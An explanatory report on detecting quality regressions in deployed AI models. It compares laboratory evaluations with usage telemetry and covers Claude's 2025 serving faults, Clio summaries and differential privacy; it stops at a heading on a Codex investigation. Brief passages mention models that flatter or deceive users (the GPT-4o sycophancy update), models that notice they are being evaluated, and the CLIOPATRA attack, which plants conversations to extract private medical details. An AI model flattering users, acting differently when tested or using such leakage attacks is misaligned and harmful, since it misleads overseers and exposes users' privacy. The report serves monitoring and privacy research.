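# Field telemetry versus laboratory evaluations for detecting regressions in deployed AI models

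## Laboratory tests, field signals and the size of a detectable regression

Companies often change the AI models they offer to the public, and occasionally a change makes the product worse, which software engineers call a regression. Developers have two main ways to find regressions. In a laboratory evaluation, the developer or an outside evaluator tests the model outside real use, on chosen tasks such as several hundred programming problems, with a program that checks each answer. Field telemetry is the data a product records while people use it, such as how often they press the thumbs-down button, ask for the same answer again or stop the model halfway. Analysts usually study this data in aggregate, without reading individual conversations.

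A model can regress in capability, meaning it solves fewer problems than before, or in behavior. If it starts to flatter or deceive its users but still solves as many problems, it has an alignment regression, which a test of problem-solving will not detect.

Even for capability alone, "worse" needs some care, since an update can help on some tasks and hurt on others. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined six updates of open-weight models for "negative flips", which are tasks that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, one version of Qwen answered that the loudest animal on Earth is the blue whale, while its successor answered the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, or P(new wrong | old right).

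Suppose the old version of a model solves 70% of a set of tasks. The new version fails a tenth of those but solves a third of the tasks the old one failed. It loses 7 points and gains 10, so the score rises to 73%, but a user whose daily work falls in the lost 7% still has good reason to complain. Sheng and Lu also looked for signs that would predict which tasks an update would break, such as the new model's low confidence in its answer, and found none that worked best across all tasks and updates. They tested small models, so the pattern may differ in the largest ones.

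### Four sources of apparent decline

When users say that a model has got worse, the cause may lie in any of four places.

The most obvious change is to the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer who trains a model further and ships it has shipped a different model, even if the name stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT more flattering. Other weight changes are less visible. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) ran the same prompts through several versions of Anthropic's model Claude. One version wrapped its output in extra metadata, and another wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. A change in format can break a program that reads the model's output even when the content is right, and an average correctness score may hide the change.

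The serving stack is the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. The same weights can give worse answers if a chip miscalculates or a request goes to a badly configured server. Outsiders find it hard to tell when this has happened. In the tests for *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check on one day and failed a check for safe encoding on the next, which may indicate a silent change in the infrastructure. This is weak evidence because models normally pick their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can also pass once and fail once.

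A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a harness for the Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes to the harness, one of which lowered the score on an internal evaluation by 3%. The changes did not affect customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface.

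Finally, the system may not have changed at all. A change in case mix, the composition of users and tasks, can move a rate while the model stays the same, much as a hospital that starts taking sicker patients will record more deaths. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and suggests that people came back from the holidays with work projects in place of hobby projects. Users' expectations also change. Someone who was delighted with a model in its first week and gives it harder tasks in its tenth may conclude that it has declined.

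A test that detects regressions from one of these sources can miss those from another. Rerunning a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) directly on the model will not expose a fault in the harness, and rerunning it on the developer's own test machines may miss a fault on the machines that serve customers.

### What developers test and what they record

OpenAI has described how it checked new versions of ChatGPT's model as of spring 2025. Automated evaluations on fixed datasets covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked with the model, a practice they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, some of which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. If the new version still looked good, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions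 and compares the results.

OpenAI says it treats its automated evaluations as a "proxy" for usefulness. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. For example, the share of coding problems a model solves is a proxy for its usefulness to programmers. A thumbs-up is a less direct proxy for whether the model helped the user, because people also like answers that agree with them.

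In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use "monitoring" to mean any measurement of a system in operation. They sort it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A drop in quality belongs mainly under functionality, which covers whether the system still works as intended, while serving faults belong under operations. They argue that tests before release cannot replace monitoring because a controlled setting leaves out the variety of real use, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models notice that they are being evaluated.

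A product can record explicit feedback and behavioural signals. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user chooses to give, such as a rating or a bug report. Behavioural signals are things the user does anyway that may reveal quality, such as undoing an edit. They are far more plentiful than explicit feedback, but each could have an explanation other than poor model quality.

| Signal | What it may mean | An innocent explanation |
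|---|---|---|
| More thumbs-down ratings | Answers have become wrong or unhelpful | The rating button has become easier to find |
| More complaints | A fault is hitting some users hard | A popular post has prompted others to write in |
| More retries | The first answer failed | The user wants several drafts to choose from |
| More interruptions | The model is on the wrong track or too slow | The user already has what they need |
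| More undone edits | The code was bad | The user was trying out an idea |
| More abandonment | The user gave up | The user got the answer and left |
| Lower retention (fewer users return) | Users have found something better | The project ended or the holidays began |

Interruptions are an example of a mixed field signal. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% of interruptions came from users who had received enough help to go on alone, another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their minds about the task. So nearly a fifth of interruptions are little or no evidence of a problem with the model. The 32% is also ambiguous, because it can include both users who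 forgot to mention something and cases where the model misread the instructions.

A proxy can also improve when the product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave people very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked more useful next to bad results. An analyst who took searches as a sign of success would have kept the bug. A fall in searches per visit is also ambiguous, since people may have found the answer sooner or given up sooner.

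Kohavi and colleagues recommended that Bing judge experiments chiefly by the number of visits per user, reasoning that satisfied people come back. This is probably the soundest behavioural signal, but it is insensitive to small changes. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) point out in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* that running an experiment longer does not make smaller effects on visits per user detectable, although it does for most other measures.

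In the laboratory, the evaluator picks the tasks and knows the right answers, so it is clear when the model has failed, but a few hundred tasks cover only a small part of what people do with the product. Field telemetry covers nearly all of that use, although the developer rarely knows what the right answer was. The record may show only that someone deleted forty lines of code, not whether the code was wrong.

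### How large a drop 500 tasks can show

Both methods have to tell a real change from chance, and the numbers this takes are larger than most people expect.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A score on the sample is then an estimate, and its standard error says how far it typically strays from the score on the whole pool. For a pass rate p on n tasks the standard error is

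√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 70%, the standard error of a single run is 2.0 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent runs is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, here 2.9 points. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 points, so an observed drop of 3 points could easily be noise. If the new version really were 3 points worse, a test of this size would detect it less than one time in five. A test of 500 tasks is realistic, since SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems from real projects, has exactly that many.

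How many tasks would be enough? The answer depends on the power of the test, its chance of detecting a drop that is really there. For 80% power at the 5% level, and a drop of size δ, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

tasks. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.03 that is about 3,660. (The new version's lower pass rate has a slightly larger variance, and allowing for it adds about a hundred.) Because δ enters as a square, halving the drop quadruples the bill: a loss of 1.5 points takes more than 14,600 tasks per version.

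The test needs far fewer tasks if both versions run the same ones. Most tasks then have the same result on both versions, so only those whose result changes affect the comparison. Suppose 105 of the 500 tasks change, 60 from pass to fail and 45 from fail to pass. The net loss is 15 tasks, or 3 points, and its standard error is about √105 / 500, or 2.0 points instead of 2.9. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb on many benchmarks, the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), half of what independent runs give. By that rule, the required number of tasks falls from 3,660 to about 1,830.

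Part of the noise that remains comes from the model, which may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Repeated attempts average this out. Miller gives a general formula for the number of tasks,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²,

where ω² is the variance across tasks of the true gap between versions A and B, σ² is the random variation in each version's answers to the same task, and K is the number of attempts per task. In Miller's example, with 198 questions, going from one attempt to ten brings the smallest detectable difference down from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts help less and less, because they leave ω² untouched.

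The gain is greatest when the two versions closely resemble each other, as they usually do when a developer checks a minor update. For two training runs that started from the same model, Wang found that the standard error on SWE-bench Verified due to the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that due to randomness in the models' answers. If an old and a new version were that similar, five attempts per task would reduce the number of tasks needed to about 400. Each version would still need about 2,000 attempts, so the developer would have fewer tasks to write but would save almost no computing.

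These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but often they are not, because several questions may concern the same passage or several bugs may come from the same project. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test with many questions per passage was three times the naive one. Published error bars may also be too narrow for other reasons. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small. Many evaluations report no standard errors. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

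A developer who only needs to detect a regression, not estimate how much users have lost, can treat the task set as fixed. This removes the sampling error from the choice of tasks, so the developer only has to average out the randomness in the model's answers. Wang warns against treating the task set as fixed when judging a model's general ability. It seems reasonable for checking whether anything has changed since yesterday, provided that the fault affects tasks in the set.

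### Counting sessions

Field telemetry has far more data, but it often has to look for much smaller changes. Suppose that users interrupt the model in 5% of sessions, and that a fault raises this to 5.2%. That is one extra interruption in 500 sessions. The same method, with the variance of each rate put in separately, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.052 × 0.948) / 0.002² ≈ 190,000

independent sessions per version. A cruder fault that raised the rate to 6% would need only about 8,200.

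Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. Two groups of 190,000 sessions would use nearly all of that research sample. The company presumably has many more sessions to draw on, but a customer with a few dozen programmers has too few to detect a change of this size from interruptions.

The 190,000 figure also assumes that sessions are independent. Some people interrupt all the time and others never do, so ten sessions from one person carry less information than one session each from ten people. If every user contributed ten sessions, and the sessions of one user had a correlation of 0.3, the required 190,000 sessions would grow to about 700,000. For this reason, Kohavi and Longbotham advise analysts to use special methods for the standard error whenever an experiment assigns users at random but counts sessions.

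The usual reason to look for a change of 0.2 percentage points is that a serious fault may affect only a few people. If a bug doubles the interruption rate from 5% to 10% in one session out of 25, the overall rate rises to only 5.2%. An analyst who knew which sessions to examine could compare just those and would need only a few hundred in each group, but nobody knows in advance which sessions to pick out.

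### Before-and-after comparisons and A/B tests

A large enough sample shows that a rate has changed, but not that the new version caused the change. Establishing the cause depends more on the choice of comparison than on the size of the sample.

The simplest method compares the week after a release with the week before. The result also reflects anything else that happened in those two weeks, including holidays, news stories, other updates and the arrival of new users. A change in the mix of users can alone account for the whole difference. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code interrupted the model in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the model) and experienced users in about 9%. If experienced users' share of turns grows by five percentage points, the overall interruption rate rises by 0.2 points with no change in the model.

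A change in case mix can also hide a regression. Suppose experienced and new users each account for half of a product's turns, and the overall interruption rate is 7%. An influx of new users then doubles the number of turns, which should lower the rate to 6% because new users' turns are interrupted less often. If a bad update meanwhile adds half a percentage point for everyone, the recorded rate is 6.5%, and the dashboard shows an improvement.

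Analysts can try to correct for this by comparing similar users, such as new users with other new users, but this accounts only for differences they have thought of and recorded. Kohavi and Longbotham give an example from Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. Heavy users run into more of both and also have more reason to stay, so the correlation doesn't mean that crashes make customers loyal.

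An A/B test controls for both known and unknown differences. It assigns users to versions at random, so the two groups resemble each other in experience, task difficulty and mood, apart from random variation that the standard error already covers. It runs both versions at the same time, so a holiday or a news story affects both groups. Kohavi and Longbotham stress that the split between the versions should stay fixed throughout, and they recommend running the test for at least a week to cover both working days and weekends. They also advise regular A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. At the 5% level, about one A/A test in twenty should show a significant difference, and if many more do, something is wrong with the set-up. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* applies the same check in the laboratory by comparing two samples of answers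 from one unchanged model.

An A/B test can miss a regression if what happens to one group affects the other. For example, if the new version overloads servers that both groups share, everyone's experience gets worse, and the groups may show no difference. An A/B test also needs people who are still using the old version. When an unnoticed fault reaches everyone at once, no such group exists, and investigators can only compare results from before and after the change until they can undo it for some users.

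## Claude's serving faults in 2025 and the privacy limits on finding them

In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving stack made some of Claude's answers worse, although the model's weights had not changed. Each fault affected only some requests, so Anthropic could have compared affected users with unaffected ones, but at first it did not know which were which. The company's evaluations did not detect the faults. Engineers found them through users' complaints, and privacy rules slowed the search.

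### Three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's products and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains Claude's serving faults in 2025.

On August 5, the routing system began to send some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. Settings that let a model handle very long texts can make it somewhat less accurate on short ones, which may be why ordinary requests got worse answers there. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted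 many more of them. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. This share is much higher than 0.8% because people send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up messages usually went there too. Sticky routing concentrates the fault among fewer people, who each get several bad answers in a row.

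The second fault began on August 25 with a configuration mistake on the TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault affected how the servers chose the next token. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and the server draws one at random from the most likely. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the TPU servers used an approximate method, which should have made mistakes only among the least likely candidates. An error in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token.

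Anthropic had encountered a related problem in December 2024. One part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and another used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and, believing they had fixed the root cause, removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler error. Whether the error appeared depended on how many requests the chip was handling together, which operations ran before and after, and even whether debugging tools were on.

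| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | Weaker answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, broken code |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | The same |
| Token selection error | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 | Odd word choices that came and went |
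| Token selection error | Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 12 (Opus 3) | The same |

The overlap explains why the complaints seemed to contradict each other. One Sonnet 4 user could get repeated bad responses while a colleague on the same model noticed nothing. An Opus user might report Thai characters that a Haiku user never saw. Customers of the cloud services were largely unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults did not reach either service. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that some people accused the company of deliberately serving a worse model to save money. Anthropic denied this.

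### Why the evaluations missed them

One reason McAllister gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Suppose it is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a 90% probability. If the server drops "Paris", the next word might be "a", but Claude can still write "a city on the Seine called Paris". A program that checks the answer for "Paris" would mark it correct.

Another reason is that Anthropic, though it evaluated its systems regularly, did not continuously run quality evaluations on the production systems that served customers. A test that bypasses the router cannot detect a routing error. The company promised to run continuous quality evaluations on its production systems in future.

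Sending evaluations along the same route as customers' requests would help detect faults, but probably not one as small as the first was in mid-August. Suppose Anthropic had sent 500 programming tasks that way. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about four tasks would have reached the wrong servers. If the model normally solves 70% of the tasks and the fault had made it fail all four, the score would have dropped by about 0.6 points, which is less than the 2-point standard error of a single run. Even in the worst hour, with 80 tasks misrouted, a fault that cut the success rate on those tasks from 70% to 60% would have lowered the score by only 1.6 points.

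An ordinary software test might have been better at catching the compiler error. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known right answer. A unit test could run the approximate method and an exact one on the same list of probabilities, and fail whenever they disagreed about the most likely token. It would need no benchmark questions or users. It would still have to try the batch sizes and settings that triggered the error, but a computer can easily try thousands of combinations. Anthropic eventually switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

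The corrupted output was also easy to check for automatically, because Thai characters are so rare in answers to English questions that a handful of cases is strong evidence of a fault. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

### How a small fault disappears in the average

Could field telemetry have found the misrouting sooner? Suppose users normally ask for a second answer in 10% of sessions, and that the fault doubles this to 20% in the 0.8% of sessions it touches. The overall retry rate becomes

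0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 20% = 10.08%.

For the usual 80% chance of detecting this rise at the 5% level, an analyst needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.1008 × 0.8992) / 0.0008² ≈ 2.2 million

sessions before the change and as many after it.

Now suppose the analyst compares sessions on the affected servers with sessions on the others. The rates are 20% and 10%, and the same formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 200

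sessions in each group. Since only one session in 125 goes to the affected servers, it takes about 25,000 sessions in total to collect 200 of them, which is still a tiny fraction of 2.2 million.

An analyst who does not know which servers are faulty, and checks 100 groups of them at the 5% level, should expect about five false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 100 keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%, but raises the number of sessions needed per group from 200 to about 470. Recording the right attribute is harder than collecting the extra sessions. A breakdown by country or subscription plan, for example, would have shown little about a routing error.

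Sticky routing raises all these figures, because one person's successive sessions may go to the same server and succeed or fail together. If each user contributed five sessions with a correlation of 0.3, the figures would grow by a factor of 2.2, to about 430 sessions per group for comparing two known groups and 4.9 million per period for the overall rate.

The fault became much easier to detect when misrouting reached 16% on August 31. Under the same assumptions, the overall retry rate would have risen to 11.6%, and about 5,900 independent sessions per period would have been enough to detect the increase. But that day was the Sunday of Labor Day weekend in the United States, so an analyst might reasonably have attributed the increase to holiday users with different tasks. Comparing servers during the same hour avoids this problem, provided that the router does not assign work to servers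 by type.

### What engineers could not read

Anthropic limits when its engineers may look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. According to the postmortem, as quoted by Willison, this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs".

Faults can still be detected within these limits. A table of retries by server contains no conversation text, so an analyst could have made the comparison above without reading any conversations. According to McAllister, Anthropic also lacked a clear way to connect the complaints it saw online with recent changes to its infrastructure. Making that connection is largely a matter of record-keeping. The following month, OpenAI tried to trace complaints about its coding agent Codex to particular hardware.

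Privacy limits matter more when engineers look for the cause of a fault, because they want the exact request that triggered it so they can run it again. Even that request may not have been enough to diagnose the compiler error, since the same prompt could fail once and succeed the next time.

A user who submits a bad conversation as feedback gives the developer both a judgement and an example that engineers can inspect. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that "helped us identify and isolate these bugs". The log does not mention any rise in retries or interruptions. The 2025 faults are therefore good evidence that explicit feedback can reveal what evaluations miss, but they do not show that behavioural signals such as these can.

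### Clio, which reads conversations so that people do not have to

Anthropic already had a tool for studying conversations without showing them to its staff. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, in which AI models read the conversations and people see only summaries of large groups of them. Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights.

A nurse in a small town might ask Claude to repair a patient spreadsheet and get back a formula with a Thai character in it. Clio would handle the conversation as follows.

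1. A model extracts "facets", such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. Its instructions are to leave out private details, so the topic might become "repair a spreadsheet formula", with no mention of the town or the patients.
2. Another program turns each topic into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups the conversations whose numbers are close. The nurse's joins others about spreadsheets.
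3. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of the extracted topics in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any that still seem to reveal something private.

Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

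The test shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but it provides little evidence about whether Clio can tell a good answer from a slightly worse one. In the nurse's case, the Thai character was lost at the first step because nobody had asked about it.

However, a question about stray characters would very probably have exposed the corrupted output. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that researchers write their own questions. Clio can tally answers to multiple-choice and numerical ones, such as how often Claude corrects itself in a conversation. It can also include facets that ordinary software computes.

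For the misrouting, suppose a model flags conversations with answers "clearly below the usual standard", and that it flags 80% of the degraded conversations but also 5% of the normal ones. With 0.8% of conversations degraded, the flagged share would rise from 5% to 5.6%. Detecting that rise would take about 22,000 conversations from before the misrouting and 22,000 from after it began, and each batch would cost about $11 at the 2024 price. Clio could plausibly have detected a problem with about a hundredth of the data that the retry rate would have needed. But only one flagged conversation in nine would come from the faulty servers, and without the server type as a facet, the analyst would not know where to look.

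The result also depends on a judgement that nobody can check against the original text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied about 250,000 conversations each. Badly worded questions put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's traffic. Anthropic also warns that if the model is asked what went wrong and has no way to answer "nothing", it will find a problem in every conversation.

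Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent and is of no use for rare events. Some of these limits are a choice, since Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final audit when it uses Clio to look for misuse, and a few authorized employees can trace those results to individual accounts. A company could in principle allow the same access when looking for faults, but users would lose some privacy.

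### How much the summaries leak

Clio's privacy protections depend on models following instructions to leave out private information. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Later researchers studied what happens when someone deliberately tries to make the system leak it.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests an attack on a local copy of Clio, using about a thousand real chats from WildChat and artificial medical conversations containing the secrets to be recovered. The attacker could add conversations to the data and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attacker correctly named the target's disease in 39% of cases. A strong model that guessed from the same three facts, without seeing Clio's summaries, was right in 22%.

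Large samples gave some protection. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms and guessed only when confident, the attack recovered the disease for 26% of targets in samples of 1,000 chats but only 2% in samples of 100,000, although all the guesses in the larger samples were correct. Clio's privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently extracted the disease, and it gave more than half of them its best possible score.

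Anthropic reached a more favorable conclusion from a different test. Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot, it gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify a user and could not. Anthropic considers planting conversations impractical because an attacker would not know the sampling period or the questions in advance, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study may know its design, and that malicious users already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude.

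The two results are compatible because they cover different attacks. The Imperial team tested whether an outsider could learn secrets from summaries already published, while Annamalai and colleagues tested what someone could learn by adding data before the summaries were produced. Anthropic's argument suggests the second attack would be difficult on the live system, but it sets no mathematical limit on what could leak.

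Even exact totals can leak private information. In Anthropic's example, a table for a cluster of 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium. The table omits the "high" category because it is too small, but anyone can subtract and find that it contains exactly one conversation.

### Differential privacy with one count

Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the results. It requires that adding or removing one person's record should barely change the probability of any result. In the form that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use, a procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results,

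Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Smaller values of the parameter ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A small δ allows a tiny chance that this limit fails.

Suppose a company records 10,000 sessions, each from a different user, and 500 of them contain an interruption. It wants to publish the count with ε = 1.

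If users trust the company with the raw data, the company can count the interruptions and add noise once, to the total. The usual noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1, so a true count of 500 might be published as 499 or 502. This adds almost nothing to the ordinary sampling variation, which has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22, for 10,000 sessions with a 5% interruption rate.

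If users do not trust the company, each device can add noise before it sends anything. With ε = 1, it reports the truth with probability e/(1 + e), about 73%, and the opposite otherwise. The company then receives about 2,920 reports of an interruption, most of them false. It knows how often devices lie, so it can subtract the expected number of false reports and rescale the rest:

estimate = (reports − 0.269 × 10,000) / 0.462.

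This gives 500 on average, but the noise now has a standard deviation of about 96.

Including sampling variation, the total variation is about 98 instead of 22, so the company would need about 20 times as many sessions for the same precision. To detect a rise in interruptions from 5% to 5.2%, it would need about 3.8 million sessions per version instead of 190,000. Users gain privacy because the company never learns for certain whether any particular user interrupted the model.

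### Why finer slices cost more

Central noise barely affects a single count for the whole product, but finding a fault like the misrouting takes many counts. Suppose the company divides the 10,000 sessions among 100 groups of servers. Each session belongs to only one group, so the company can publish all 100 counts, each with the same noise as before, without weakening the privacy guarantee. But each group has only 100 sessions and about five interruptions. Ordinary sampling variation in that count is about 2.2, so the noise of 1.4 is no longer negligible. The company would need about a third more sessions to offset the noise.

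The noise needed grows faster when slices overlap. If the company also wants breakdowns by categories such as model, country and app version, each session appears in several tables, and every table reveals a little more about it. Under the basic rule in Liu and colleagues, the values of ε add up. To publish ten breakdowns with a total ε of 1, the company can give each an ε of 0.1, which raises the noise in every count to a standard deviation of about 14. That much noise makes the count useless for a group where the company expects five interruptions, but it would still be smaller than the sampling variation in a count over all 10,000 sessions.

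Repeated monitoring has the same problem. If a user comes back every day and the company publishes a daily count with ε = 1, that user's total ε after a month is 30. Multiple sessions in one day also matter. If one person can contribute up to ten sessions to a count, the noise has to be ten times larger than for a single session to hide that person's whole contribution.

Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies these ideas to a simplified version of Clio. It adds noise when it forms the clusters and when it counts their members. Then a model picks a few keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the keywords with the highest noisy counts.

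The protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues found that Urania covered 72% of the ordinary pipeline's topics at the weakest privacy setting and about 8% at the strongest, while the number of clusters fell from around 3,700 to 300. When one user asked how to extract the last character of a file and convert it to hexadecimal, the ordinary system labeled the request "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests". Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources", a cluster too broad to help anyone find a fault in a few coding sessions.

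The weakest setting also guarantees little privacy. Its values of ε add up to at least 16, so in the worst case one conversation could change the probability of a result by a factor of almost nine million. Protection in practice may be much better. In a small leakage test at an even looser setting, a detector used to determine whether the data included one sensitive conversation scored 0.53 on Urania and 0.58 on the ordinary pipeline, where 0.5 is guessing. The difference is small, and Liu and colleagues note that a more careful attack could do better against either.

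Annamalai and colleagues tried such an attack. The attacker's confident guesses were always right against Clio with Claude models. They were right 48% of the time against a version of Urania with ε = 25, and 65% of the time with ε = 50. Even these loose privacy settings protected users better than Clio's auditor did, but they were far from safe. Urania's guarantee also covers only a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone who has had hundreds.

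A later study suggests that strong privacy guarantees are workable for simple questions at Google's scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. The total ε for all published statistics was at most 0.04. One of the 21 features counted was a retry signal, the "full reprompt", in which a user discards an image and asks again with nearly the same words. The study pooled 90 days of data to compare purposes such as marketing and education, so it was not designed to find a fault that lasted a week on a few servers.

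Finding such a fault also requires looking at attributes in combination. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with formal guarantees, notes that existing work mostly treats each attribute separately and publishes a noisy table for each. Separate tables of retries and servers do not show which servers had the retries. To learn that, the company has to count each combination, which makes the counts small again.

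### The users who are missing

Privacy rules also remove some users from the data. The 2024 Clio research excluded business customers, including everyone who used Claude through the API, and customers with "zero retention" contracts, which forbid Anthropic to keep their data. The 2026 pilot covered only consumer plans, and its Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's replays of past conversations also exclude some traffic.

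Noise from differential privacy matters less as the sample grows, but a larger sample does not help if it leaves out the affected users. If a fault affects only servers that handle business traffic, even ten million consumer sessions will not show it. The misrouting in August 2025 came close to this situation. Someone who saw only Bedrock's traffic would have found at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests affected, while the overall figure reached 16%.

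The users missing from the data probably differ from those who remain. Hospitals, banks and law firms have the strongest reasons to demand zero retention, and they may also give Claude some of its most demanding work. If they interrupt the model more often than others do, the recorded rate will be too low, but a change in it could still reveal a fault. The rate becomes misleading if the fault mainly affects their kind of task, or if the mix of people who share data changes. For example, experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and new users 5%. If the two groups have equal shares of turns and half of the experienced users opt out, the recorded rate falls from 7% to 6.3% even though the model is the same.

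A contract that forbids a company to store conversations may still allow it to record that a request failed or that a user retried, along with the server and the time. Counts of these events could have pointed engineers to the misrouted requests, but could not have distinguished wrong answers from ones users merely disliked. Engineers would still have needed another customer's permission to look at an example.

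## The Codex investigation of October 2025

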